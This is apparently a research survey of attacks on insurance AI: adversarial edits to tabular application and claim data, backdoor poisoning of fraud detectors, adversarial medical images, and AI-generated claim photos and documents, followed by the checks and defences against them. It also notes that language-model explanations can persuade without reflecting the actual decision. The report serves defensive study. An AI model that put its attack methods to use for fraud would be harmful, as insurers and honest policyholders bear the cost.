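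When a language model writes the explanation, its fluency can also mislead. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article on the use of models to interpret legal texts, argues that a persuasive answer does not prove a principled process, because models can produce convincing legal prose without doing the reasoning. A householder could receive a clear, polite letter about gradual leaks that has little to do with what affected the score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that when an institution settles a disputed meaning in the ordinary way, there is usually a traceable argument and an identifiable author to challenge. A customer told only that the system classified the loss as gradual has no such argument or author to challenge.

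The householder could describe the pipe again, more precisely, but a second account that is more favourable than the first looks like a changed story, and a fraud model may flag it as one. The insurer can avoid that risk by asking what "a while" meant, running the claim again with "about an hour" in its place, and checking whether the decision changes.

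## How can applicants and claimants get past models that score form fields and codes?

An online application for car insurance gives a driver a menu of occupations, a box for yearly mileage and some yes-or-no questions. The driver can't add a hidden sentence to a drop-down menu, and the model also uses fields the driver never fills in, such as the record of past claims. The driver therefore has far fewer ways to manipulate the result than someone writing a free-text account of a burst pipe. But a false entry is harder to notice than an odd sentence, because 9,000 miles a year looks as normal as 12,000.

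### What a form lets people change

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data, meaning data in rows and fields. It describes three constraints on a realistic attack. Some fields, such as date of birth, can't change. Each value has to be valid, so an age must fall in a plausible range and a car can't be 60% petrol and 40% diesel. Fields also have to agree with one another, so a 22-year-old can't have held a licence for ten years, and the items in the kitchen claim have to add up to the total.

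Attacks designed for images often break these constraints when researchers apply them to forms. They can therefore have a high success rate against the model even when ordinary validation software would reject the altered records before the model received them.

Insurers can also check some fields more easily than others. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can slightly misstate their own weight without raising suspicion, whereas an insurer can easily disprove a false weight for a car.

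Forms also differ from pictures in that even a large lie on a form doesn't change the correct answer. The correct label of a photograph depends on what the photograph shows, so an attacker who changes it too much changes the label. But the correct price of a car policy depends on the driver, and someone who drives 12,000 miles a year should be priced for 12,000 miles, however few they report. Most attack research limits the size of a change, following work on images. For forms, it makes more sense to base limits on which fields a person can change and what happens if the insurer checks them.

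### Searching for a record that passes

Suppose *x* is the truthful record and *f* is the insurer's model. The attacker looks for another record *x′* that matches *x* in every fixed field, satisfies all the rules that link the fields, and gives *f*(*x′*) = "accept". If several records qualify, the attacker picks the one easiest to fake.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *FraudBench* that it matters a great deal whether the attacker applies the rules during the search or only afterwards. One of their four datasets contains 1.34 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Lending is a reasonable stand-in for underwriting because the borrower supplies their income and the loan's purpose, while a credit bureau supplies much of the history. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict defaults and held back roughly 27,000 loans for testing. Their white-box attack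 changed the fields in ten steps, keeping each numeric field within a tenth of a standard deviation of its true value.

The monthly instalment on a loan of amount *L*, at a monthly interest rate *r* over *t* months, is *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1). A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the loan amount to $9,000, it must also lower the instalment to $298.93, or the lender's software can recalculate the instalment and reject the record.

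The table gives the average number of valid altered records that changed the model's prediction, for these loans and for a dataset of online card payments.

| How the attack handled the rules | Loans | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, then discarded invalid records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repaired the record after every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repaired it and left uneditable fields alone | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

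Both models look safe in the first row only because the attack produced impossible records, which a borrower who knows the instalment formula would avoid.

Freezing the fields that customers can't edit nearly eliminated attacks on the card-payment dataset, where those fields held most of the useful information. On the loan dataset, it produced more valid attacks, probably because the search no longer broke other rules by altering credit-bureau data. The loan model relied heavily on fields that borrowers can influence. An insurer could learn a lot about its own exposure by checking how much of a score comes from answers that nobody else has confirmed.

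These counts include any change of prediction, even one that turns a good loan into a predicted default, which no borrower would want, so they don't measure successful fraud. The loan model was also weak to begin with. It scored 0.308 on a measure of how well it ranked defaulters above other borrowers, compared with about 0.20 for a random ranking. Many fraud teams use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, instead of neural networks. A black-box attack that ignored the rules changed about 290 of a tree model's loan predictions, compared with about 2,800 of the neural network's.

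An earlier benchmark suggests that a model's accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to how well it will resist one. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five neural network designs using loans from the same lender, with 28 fields and nine rules, to try to turn refusals into approvals. With ordinary training, one design's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 7.9%, while another that started lower, at 66.4%, fell only to 53.6%.

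Keeping the rules secret may not help much either, because the software in *CaFA* (2025) works them out from example records and then searches for altered records that obey them.

There is less direct evidence from insurance. *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that changing one or a few fields can strongly affect models that predict insurance claims or detect fraud. The abstract gives no figures, and adds that the danger depends on how easily someone could manipulate those fields.

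### The claim-fraud study with a 99% success rate

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports an attack that got past two fraud detectors 99% of the time without access to the training data or the models' internals.

The data concern cars, despite the paper's title, and come from a public dataset of 1,000 records. Pang and Li used 750 of these for training and 200 for testing. The fields that most influenced the detectors' results included the severity of the incident, the amount claimed for the vehicle and the policyholder's hobbies.

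The attack trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into records. The generator repeatedly submits records to a detector, receives a reward based on the detector's result, and adjusts its output until nearly everything it produces passes. The abstract describes this as "subtly modifying real insurance records", but the generator starts from random numbers.

Pang and Li don't show that the generated records are possible claims. Their procedure allows a record to combine a trivial incident with an enormous repair bill, or to break other rules that a claims form would enforce. They also don't show that the records disguise real fraud. A fraudster has to get a particular false claim paid, such as $9,000 for the theft of a car that nobody stole. If a record made from noise describes no event, no fact makes "not fraudulent" the wrong answer.

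The detectors were also easy to fool. One of them, a network designed for sequences of data, was 75% accurate but had an F1 score of 0.419. By the paper's formula, it made nearly three mistakes for every fraud it caught. The other, a gradient-boosted tree model called XGBoost, was about 81% accurate. But when Pang and Li added random noise to records and kept the versions XGBoost got wrong, its accuracy fell to 7%. If random noise works that well, the generator's 99% success rate may reflect the detector's weakness more than the attack's quality. That rate also counts batches of records, not individual claims.

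The result shows that a program can use the outputs of these two detectors to find inputs they accept. This is a weakness if an attacker can submit thousands of test claims and see the answers, which insurers don't normally allow. It doesn't show that 99% of frauds, or any particular share, could get past an insurer. A useful test would start with known frauds, freeze the fields a claimant can't alter, keep the payout large enough to make the fraud worthwhile, and count how many still pass.

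### When a change is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers whether an applicant would make the effort to change their record so that it passes, while the studies above test whether an attacker can find one that does. It describes a game in which an institution publishes its rule and each person then decides whether to change their own features. In its example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

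Formally, a person with features *x* chooses the features *x′* that maximise *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*), where *f* is the value of the outcome and *c* is the cost of the change. People therefore change their features only when the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose an insurer scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts those who score at least 50. Applicants whose true score is 50 or more deserve to be accepted. Acceptance is worth $100 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $10 a point. An applicant with a true score of 45 will pay $50 to reach the threshold. One with a true score of 40 would have to pay $100 and so has nothing to gain. The insurer therefore accepts everyone with a true score of 41 or more, including those from 41 to 49, whom it meant to refuse.

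It can respond by raising the threshold to 60. Now only people with a true score of at least 51 find it worthwhile to make up the difference.

| Applicant's true score | Threshold 50 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45, willing to game | Pays $50, accepted | Would have to pay $150, refused |
| 55, willing to game | Accepted at no cost | Pays $50, accepted |
| 55, unwilling to game | Accepted at no cost | Refused |
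| 65 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

If everyone games the score whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, the insurer's only mistake now is to refuse people who score exactly 50. But deserving applicants who score between 51 and 59 have to spend between $10 and $90 to qualify, which used to cost them nothing. Those who answer truthfully and do nothing to raise their score lose their cover. The higher threshold therefore does the most harm to honest applicants, whom the insurer should want to reward.

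*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people must pay to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't make its decisions more accurate in the face of gaming without increasing this burden. The burden can also fall unevenly. If someone without a broker or a good command of the language must pay $20 instead of $10 to raise their score by a point, a true score of 55 is no longer enough, because the five missing points cost $100, which is as much as acceptance is worth.

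The model assumes that people know the rule and calculate well, which few insurance customers do. If nobody games the rule, raising the threshold to 60 only refuses good applicants. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

The example also leaves out the penalty for being caught lying. Real improvement costs money, but typing a false number is free, so no threshold will stop someone who is prepared to lie and expects no check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds this penalty. If the insurer detects a false entry with probability *p*, and being caught leaves the applicant worse off than acceptance by an amount *D*, the expected loss from lying is *p* × *D*. A 5% chance of losing $2,000, for example, offsets a $100 gain. Whether an applicant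 can game a field therefore depends on the insurer's checking, including any random audits, as much as on the field itself.

### Quotes and health questions

Online quotes make it easy to learn how a model prices each field. Suppose a chef who drives 12,000 miles a year gets a quote of $1,000. Changing only the mileage to 9,000 lowers it to $910, and changing only the job to "kitchen manager" lowers it to $940. After three free quotes, the chef knows that the model adds about $30 for each extra thousand miles and $60 for "chef" instead of "kitchen manager". An attacker who sees only acceptances and refusals would need many more attempts to learn as much.

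Some of these changes are honest. Someone who runs a small kitchen and also cooks in it can truthfully pick either job. Yearly mileage is a forecast, and a driver who expects to cover between 9,000 and 12,000 miles can honestly enter 10,000. An insurer that stores its quotes can compare the final application with the earlier ones. But people also change answers to correct typing errors or to find out what a longer commute would cost, so a difference is a better reason to ask the applicant about it than to accuse them.

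Drivers can also keep accidents out of their claims history, which comes from the insurer's own records, by paying for repairs themselves. Many insurers use a bonus-malus system, which lowers the premium after years without a claim and raises it after a claim. If a scraped door costs $400 to repair and a claim would add $150 a year to the premium for three years, the driver saves $50 by paying the garage. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) models a market in which customers make this calculation and two insurers set their prices in response.

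In life insurance, the important lies are often in the answers to health questions, such as whether the applicant smokes. In a model that Kühlem and colleagues trained to predict health claims, smoking and age affected the prediction more than any other field. Suppose a life policy costs a smoker $70 a month and a non-smoker $30. A smoker who ticks "non-smoker" saves $480 a year with no effort, so the only deterrent is the chance of being caught. The insurer can raise that chance with a nicotine test or a request for medical records, but either would slow down an underwriting process that it advertises as instant.

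Non-disclosure also includes leaving things out. An applicant may omit a hospital visit to get a lower price, or because it was nine years ago and turned out to be nothing serious. The field is blank in both cases, so a model that scores only the form cannot tell them apart.

### Upcoding

Medical providers do the same with billing codes, on a larger scale and in a more organised way. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that upcoding could already count as an adversarial attack.

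In the newest figures, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, linked AI tools that US hospitals use to choose codes with $942 million in extra costs for its members from 2023 to 2025, according to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026). About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for treatment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The insurers' researchers looked, for instance, at anaemia after major bowel surgery. Software is well suited to finding such diagnoses because a single laboratory value may suggest one.

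Strategic classification suggests a simple reason this might happen. Suppose a hospital pays a human coder $40 to search a patient's file for an overlooked diagnosis, and the average search adds $25 to the bill. The hospital won't search. If software can do the search for $1, the hospital will search every file, even though the patients and the insurer's rules are the same.

But that account fits honest coding as well as upcoding. If the anaemia was real and met the medical definition, the new bill is correct and the old ones were too low. The association found no corresponding change in patients' care, which points towards upcoding, although a patient can have a condition that needs no extra treatment. The association's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, said "there may be an element of correct coding there" but considered upcoding more likely. The American Hospital Association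 objected that the analysis lacked context. Companies that sell the tools blame the billing system instead of AI, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

Each of these parties has money at stake. The $942 million is best read as the insurers' estimate of what more intensive coding cost them, an unknown part of which was unwarranted. Independent clinicians could estimate that part by checking a random sample of the patient files against the diagnostic definitions.

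The US government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, so in this programme it is the insurers, rather than applicants or claimants, who gain by recording more diagnoses. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that upcoding in the programme would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.

Larger estimates often include more than upcoding. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. That sum also includes favourable selection, which USC Schaeffer's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes as insurers attracting people who cost less than their recorded health would predict, even without extra coding. The Committee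 for Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* separates the two effects and attributes $470 billion to coding between 2026 and 2035.

Even the coding part is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites a government analysis that puts excess coding at only 1.5% to 2%, below other estimates. The group has an interest in a low figure, but the analysis comes from the agency that runs the programme.

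That agency responded partly by changing its payment formula in 2024, when it removed angina and a form of malnutrition and gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. These changes reduce the reward for upcoding, but they also make the formula less sensitive to patients who really are malnourished or have diabetic complications.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that it is generally a mistake to exclude a code just because insurers can manipulate it. Exclusion makes sense when another field carries similar information and is harder to manipulate. A code that predicts costs well may be worth keeping if the alternatives are equally easy to manipulate. The researchers tested their method on simulated upcoding, but not yet on insurers who can adapt to it.

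### Where lawful choice ends

Whether an applicant has misrepresented something depends mostly on whether the answers behind the contract were true, not on how many quotes they tried. A chef who picks a different but equally accurate job title has not misrepresented anything. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 requires consumers to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything to the insurer. They no longer have to guess what else the insurer might want to know, and a court will consider how clear and specific the insurer's questions were.

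An insurer has a remedy for a false answer only if the consumer failed to take reasonable care and the truth would have changed the insurer's decision or terms. If the mistake was careless and lowered the price, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion. For example, if it charged £300 when the correct premium was £400, it has to pay 75% of the claim, or £3,000 on a £4,000 loss. If the misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the contract from the start and refuse every claim.

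To prove that a falsehood was deliberate or reckless, the insurer must show that the consumer knew the answer was untrue or misleading, or didn't care, and knew that the matter was relevant to the insurer, or didn't care. Repeated quotes could be evidence that the consumer knew it was relevant, since someone who entered three mileages, watched the price fall and bought the policy with the lowest mileage would struggle to argue that they didn't know mileage mattered.

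In New York, an applicant's misrepresentation is material if the insurer would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. A material misrepresentation can void the policy even if it was an innocent mistake. However, the state generally bars insurers from contesting a life insurance policy once it has been in force for two years during the insured person's lifetime.

That time limit protects families from an insurer that searches for old errors after a death, but it also weakens the deterrent against lying. Suppose the smoker who saves $480 a year has a $500,000 policy and a 0.3% chance of dying within the first two years. Even if the insurer were certain to discover the lie, the family's expected loss would be $1,500, while the saving over 20 years would be $9,600. The lie is still unlawful, but a test before the insurer issues the policy would deter it more than checking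 after a death.

Another drawback of checking late is that an insurer may refuse a whole death benefit over a disputed answer from years earlier, after the person who could have explained it has died. That is about as severe as a penalty for a form entry can be. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution that doesn't bear the cost of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with few checks, while a planner who counts that cost will prefer milder penalties with more checks.

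A US hospital that knowingly submits a false claim to Medicare violates the False Claims Act, which counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. A hospital that accepted every diagnosis code its software suggested, without anyone checking the patient files, might struggle to argue that its errors were innocent.

### Poisoned training records

A fraudster could also try to corrupt the model through its training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds records that share a particular pattern, labelled with the answer they want the model to learn. The model behaves normally until it receives a claim with that pattern. For example, a fraud ring could plant records in which an unusual combination of car colour, accident time and repair type is always labelled honest. If the fraud detector learns this link from enough planted records, the ring could later use the same combination in false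 claims.

Kühlem and colleagues tested backdoors using two public insurance datasets, one for predicting the cost of health claims and the other for detecting car-insurance fraud. They trained a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model on each. The backdoors worked well on the models from one dataset, even with few planted records, but poorly on the models from the other, so it is hard to predict how vulnerable a particular insurer would be.

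The attacker also needs a way into the training data, such as false claims that the insurer has already paid. Biarese's *AdvBench* simulated a similar route in banking, where fraud detectors retrained every two weeks on data that included the fraudulent transactions they had missed. If an insurer waited for investigations to finish before labelling claims as honest, the attack would be slower and more expensive, but the model would still learn to treat undiscovered fraud as honest.

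## How do altered or generated photographs and documents affect automated claims?

Insurers ask for photographs and receipts partly because anyone can type a false figure into a form. But an image model can misread an accurate picture, and a picture it reads correctly may still be false.

Suppose the leak in the kitchen claim left one cupboard door slightly swollen. The householder photographs the door and adds a pattern, too faint to see, that is calculated to make the model classify the damage as severe. An employee who opens the file sees a slightly swollen door. The altered photograph is an adversarial example because the correct label is still "slight damage", but the model labels it "severe damage".

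If a householder uses an image generator to add a collapsed ceiling to a photograph, the model and a human employee would both report a collapsed ceiling, because both would be correctly describing a false picture.

Engineers can make a model more resistant to the faint pattern by training it on altered images with their correct labels. That doesn't help with the generated image of the ceiling, because "collapsed ceiling" is its correct label, and a model that never misread an image would still overestimate the damage. A detector of generated images looks for the traces that generators leave, so it can help with the ceiling image but not with the altered photograph of the door, which came from a real camera. Shrinking the file may destroy a faint pattern, but the generated image would still show a collapsed ceiling.

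### A mammogram that a model labels as cancer

Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) worked through the faint-pattern attack for health insurance in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, the companion study that Luciano and colleagues mention.

The images came from a public collection of 323 mammograms, each 1,024 pixels square. Amerirad and colleagues used the 116 that showed an abnormality, 64 of them benign and 52 malignant. They trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of model for analyzing images, to tell benign from malignant, and added rotated copies of the images to give it more examples.

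Their main attack, projected gradient descent, is white-box. It uses the model's gradients to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. It then moves every pixel a tiny step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a set limit from its original value, and repeats.

Tiny changes to many pixels can alter a model's output because their effects add up. Take a simplified model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If the weights average 0.0002 in size, moving a million pixels by 0.01 each, in whichever direction raises the score, increases the log-odds of "malignant" by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0002 = 2, enough to raise the probability from 27% to 73%.

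| Largest change allowed to any pixel | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.7% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% |
| 0.005 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 43.1% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in such work, a change of 0.005 is little more than one step on a 256-step grey scale. With a change of 0.010, the model did worse than a program that calls every tumour benign, which would be right about 55% of the time on the original images. Amerirad and colleagues note that larger changes cause the model to make mistakes more often but are easier for a trained person to spot.

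The paper also tests a universal attack, which uses one pattern for many images. It shows examples in which the pattern changed the model's classification of a tumour from benign to malignant, sometimes with higher confidence than in its original classification, but gives no overall success rate. A universal pattern would suit a dishonest clinic better than a dishonest patient, since the clinic could add it to every scan.

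The paper's accuracy figures for the model before the attack are inconsistent. It reports 97% test accuracy, but also success rates of 97.7% on malignant tumours and 99.76% on benign ones, which would put overall accuracy above 97%. The accuracies in the attack table all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 123. There were only 116 original images, so the test set probably included rotated copies. If the training set contained other rotations of the same tumours, the test was easy and the model may have been less accurate than it looked.

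Amerirad and colleagues reason that a malignant diagnosis would bring a larger payment, but their experiment involved no policy, claim or payment amount. Accuracy falls both when a benign tumour is classified as malignant and when a malignant one is classified as benign, which no claimant would want, and the table doesn't separate the two errors. They tested the attack only with access to the model's gradients, which a patient wouldn't have for an insurer's model. They also accept that an insurer is more likely to catch the change if it holds other medical data about the patient.

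The study is good evidence that a small medical image classifier is fragile, but it only weakly supports the idea that anyone could collect on a false cancer claim. A fraudster might find it easier to paste a tumour from one scan into another, which could mislead a radiologist as well as a model. Amerirad and colleagues list this method among older forms of tampering.

### How generated evidence enters a claim

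An app-based claim normally starts with an upload. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, shows a photograph of minor water damage and a version altered with AI to make the damage look worse. Allianz UK (2026) has also warned that people use altered images to inflate claims, from escapes of water to car damage.

In the kitchen claim, the householder would photograph the stain, use an image generator to extend it across the ceiling, and upload the result. The claims system's image model would estimate a large repair, and the system would treat that estimate as a measurement when calculating the final score. The householder could also generate a builder's quote for the same repair. Software that compares the documents would find that they agree, but this is weak evidence for the claim because the same person produced them all.

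Documents may need no photograph at all. Chakraborty (2026), in *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain*, describes a man in the Netherlands who submitted several travel claims in early 2025 with generated invoices, hospital discharge summaries and stamped doctors' notes. A model that extracts dates and costs from such papers would fill in its fields correctly. (This is different from hiding text in a PDF, where the page that a person sees may be perfectly honest.)

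Most of the other examples involve car claims. Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes an Allianz case in which someone copied a picture of a van from social media, used AI to add a crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for the repair. A claim that small may get only light checks. The British insurer Admiral has found people photographing one damaged car and changing the number plate to claim twice, according to Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. In both cases most of the picture is genuine, which makes the false part harder to spot.

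Fraudsters can also misuse photographs without AI. Andrew Gill, who leads counter-fraud work at the Insurance Council of Australia, argues in Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls* that the more pressing problem is organised criminals sending the same damage photos to several insurers. The photos can be unaltered, and an insurer may have no way of knowing that a competitor has already paid for the same damage. Wood (2026) reports in *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front foot* that Australia's insurance industry is introducing a shared system to find such patterns before payment.

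### What the fraud totals count

British insurers, including Aviva (2026) and Admiral, publish large fraud totals, often in the same press release as a warning about AI. *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* (Actuarial Post) gives figures from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, and *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) gives Zurich's.

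| Whose figures | Total | What the total counts | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva, 2025 | Over 18,400 claims, £233m | "Suspect" claims | In a "growing number", with no count |
| ABI, 2025 | 93,900 claims, £1.34bn | Detected claims | Mentioned as a risk, with no count |
| Allianz UK, 2025 | Over 34,200 cases, nearly £174m | Fraud "cases" it combatted | In some cases it describes |
| Admiral, 2025 | £86.8m | Detected claims | AI-altered evidence "contributing" |
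| Zurich, 12 months to late 2026 | 4,359 claims, £109.3m | Detected claims | The total covers fraud of every kind |

None of these figures is a total of frauds proven in court or of claims with AI-made evidence. Adding them up would also be a mistake, because the ABI's figure presumably includes many claims that its members report separately.

Aviva's release is easy to misread. It mentions more than 37 years of prison and suspended sentences for the most serious offences, but the 18,400 claims are only suspected frauds. The £233 million includes Direct Line, an insurer Aviva bought in July 2025, but the remark about AI excludes it. This was the first year that Aviva combined the two businesses, so the "record" may partly reflect the purchase.

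*AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes over £230 million in fraudulent claims to fake scenes and documents made with AI. Aviva didn't say that, and much of the fraud the company describes is ordinary exaggeration of repair costs, injuries and lost earnings.

Admiral's total rose 71% from £50.9 million in 2024, which could mean more fraud, better detection or both. In the ABI's figures, the value of detected fraud rose 14%, but the number of cases fell 2.7%. The most common type was still the exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases. The fall in cases is some evidence that cheap image generators have not caused a large increase in small false claims, but it is weak evidence because the figures exclude fakes that insurers did not detect.

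Nobody knows how many fake photographs and documents get past insurers. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance fraud* states that there is not yet an estimate of the value of undetected fraud in Australia. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that Australian insurers concede their defences haven't kept up with doctored photos and invented paperwork, but this concession doesn't show how many fakes succeed. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* reports that 66% of insurers in a Verisk survey thought fraud with digital media often went undetected. That figure also reflects opinion, and Verisk sells fraud-detection tools to insurers.

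The closest figure to a rate comes from a compilation by another vendor, Ventavid. In Sweden in 2022, 5% of rejected claims had manipulated attachments, such as receipts or images with a changed date or place. This figure covers only rejected claims and predates today's image generators. Ventavid also lists figures from Verisk's detection network, in which 0.5% of images were duplicates, 0.02% came from the internet, and 1% had suspicious metadata. A duplicate may only be an accidental repeat upload.

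### What each check can establish

Inspecting photographs more closely doesn't seem to work as a way to detect manipulation. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, found that people trying to spot AI-manipulated photographs of damage were right only 50% of the time, and that experienced professionals did no better than chance. Insurers are more optimistic about their own abilities. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, and 32% were very confident that they could detect deepfakes.

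The alternatives answer narrower questions.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Image forensics | The file has traces of editing or generation | Whether the edit was dishonest |
| Metadata | The date, place and device recorded in the file | Whether someone changed that record |
| Signed provenance record | Nobody has altered the file since a known device or program signed it | Whether the scene in front of the camera was real |
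| Several angles, with an object for scale | The damage has a consistent shape and size | When the damage happened |
| Live video | The damage is there now | What caused it, or whether an earlier claim covered it |

Image forensics relies on the regular noise and compression patterns that a camera leaves across a photograph. An edited patch may break these patterns, and a generated image may have different ones. But saving the file again or sending it through a messaging app can blur these traces, and a new generator may leave traces that the detection software wasn't trained to recognize. Milliman reports that advanced forensic tools often struggle and that off-the-shelf tools give mixed results. These findings don't include error rates, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how many fakes a tool would miss or how many genuine photographs it would flag.

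Metadata checks take little effort, but Milliman notes that they are easy to bypass. Ordinary software can change a file's recorded date. The checks still catch careless people, which is useful when many frauds are opportunistic.

A provenance record is harder to forge. The camera or editing program computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Changing any pixel changes the code, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The best-known standard is C2PA, which can also record edits. Unlike most of the other checks, a signature would expose both the faint pattern on the cupboard door and the generated ceiling, because neither file would match the code that the camera signed. But someone could display the false ceiling on a good screen and photograph it, and the signature on that photograph would be valid. Many genuine photographs have no record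 because the phone doesn't create one or an app removes it, so a missing record shouldn't count against a claimant.

Debevoise also suggests asking for several photographs from different angles and distances, for native files, or for original documents by post. Several angles make forgery harder because every view has to show the same crack in the same place. This protection may weaken as generators get better at keeping an object consistent between pictures. Native files preserve more of the traces that forensic software needs. Requiring documents by post doesn't rule out forgery, because a claimant can generate a receipt, print it and post it.

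Live video is harder to fake because the adjuster chooses what to look at next. The adjuster can ask the householder to open the cupboard, press the swollen wood, or walk from the sink to the front door and show the house number. Someone relying on a prepared picture can't meet these requests. Debevoise recommends live video inspections and more in-person visits, but gives no error rates for any of its suggestions.

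A video call takes an employee's time. If the call costs £50 and always exposes a fake, it saves money on the £1,000 van claim only when the chance of fraud is above 5%.

A householder can commit an old kind of fraud by submitting an unedited photograph of last year's leak, or of a neighbour's ceiling. Even a perfect test of authenticity would not detect this, because the photograph is unaltered. Checking the date and using live video might expose it.

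### When an insurer rejects a real photograph

An insurer that grows suspicious of photographs can also refuse honest claims. Baluch (2026), in *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors*, reports that insurers increasingly question whether the photographs they receive are real. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British loss adjusters Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*. Nobody appears to have published a rate for this error, but there are signs that insurers encounter it. In Verisk's survey, 35% of senior managers named false positives as a problem with detection tools and 38% named missed fraud, as Overman reports in *AI Tools Fuel New Era of Insurance Fraud, According to Verisk*.

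A detector may flag a photograph that nobody has edited. Because most claims are honest, even a fairly accurate detector could flag more real photographs than fakes. An insurer may also wrongly conclude that a claim is false because the detector correctly found an edit. The policyholder might have used an AI tool to brighten a dark picture of a leaking pipe under the sink, or to remove a child from the background. Phones also sharpen and combine images automatically, and none of these changes shows whether the pipe leaked.

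The penalty can far exceed the value of the disputed item. Debevoise explains that many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and Aviva rejects entire claims once it uncovers exaggeration. A false alarm about one photograph of a $200 rug could therefore lead an insurer to reject the householder's entire kitchen claim. If the builder has already replaced the ceiling by then, the householder can't retake the photograph.

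The law gives some protection to people who dispute a refusal. Debevoise advises US insurers to consider whether they could prove intentional and material deception rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate. It adds that insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim when the proof of fraud isn't definitive. Australian courts want strong and compelling evidence before they accept an allegation of fraud, according to Insurance Business' *How serious a risk is AI-driven insurance fraud?*. A detector's score would be weak evidence if its error rate were unknown.

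In a liability claim, a driver who caused a collision could exploit doubt about whether footage is real by alleging that the victim's dashcam video is AI-generated, without altering the file or creating any evidence. If the insurer's software refers the video to an employee who only watches it, that employee may be no better at telling whether it is real than the people in Milliman's test. To settle the question, the employee would have to check other evidence, such as the original memory card or the dent in the car.

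## How well do defences that check the input or harden the model work?

An insurer can check or clean an input before a model reads it, or change the model so that a manipulated input affects it less. Judging either kind of defence takes more than one measure. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on protecting text classifiers from word swaps, uses two standard ones. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of those correctly labelled texts that it still labels correctly after an attack. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 80% accuracy under attack labels about 72% of attacked texts correctly (0.9 × 0.8), assuming the attack doesn't fix any of its earlier mistakes.

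An insurer also needs to know how many honest claims a defence blocks, since a filter that rejected every document would stop every attack.

### Training on manipulated examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters *θ* to reduce its average error on the training examples. Adversarial training first searches for the altered version *x′* of each example *x* that causes the largest error, then adjusts *θ* to reduce that error. Formally, it minimises the average of max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*), where *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, *L* measures the error and *y* is the correct label. The search covers only the kinds of alteration that engineers allow, so the model may learn nothing about other kinds.

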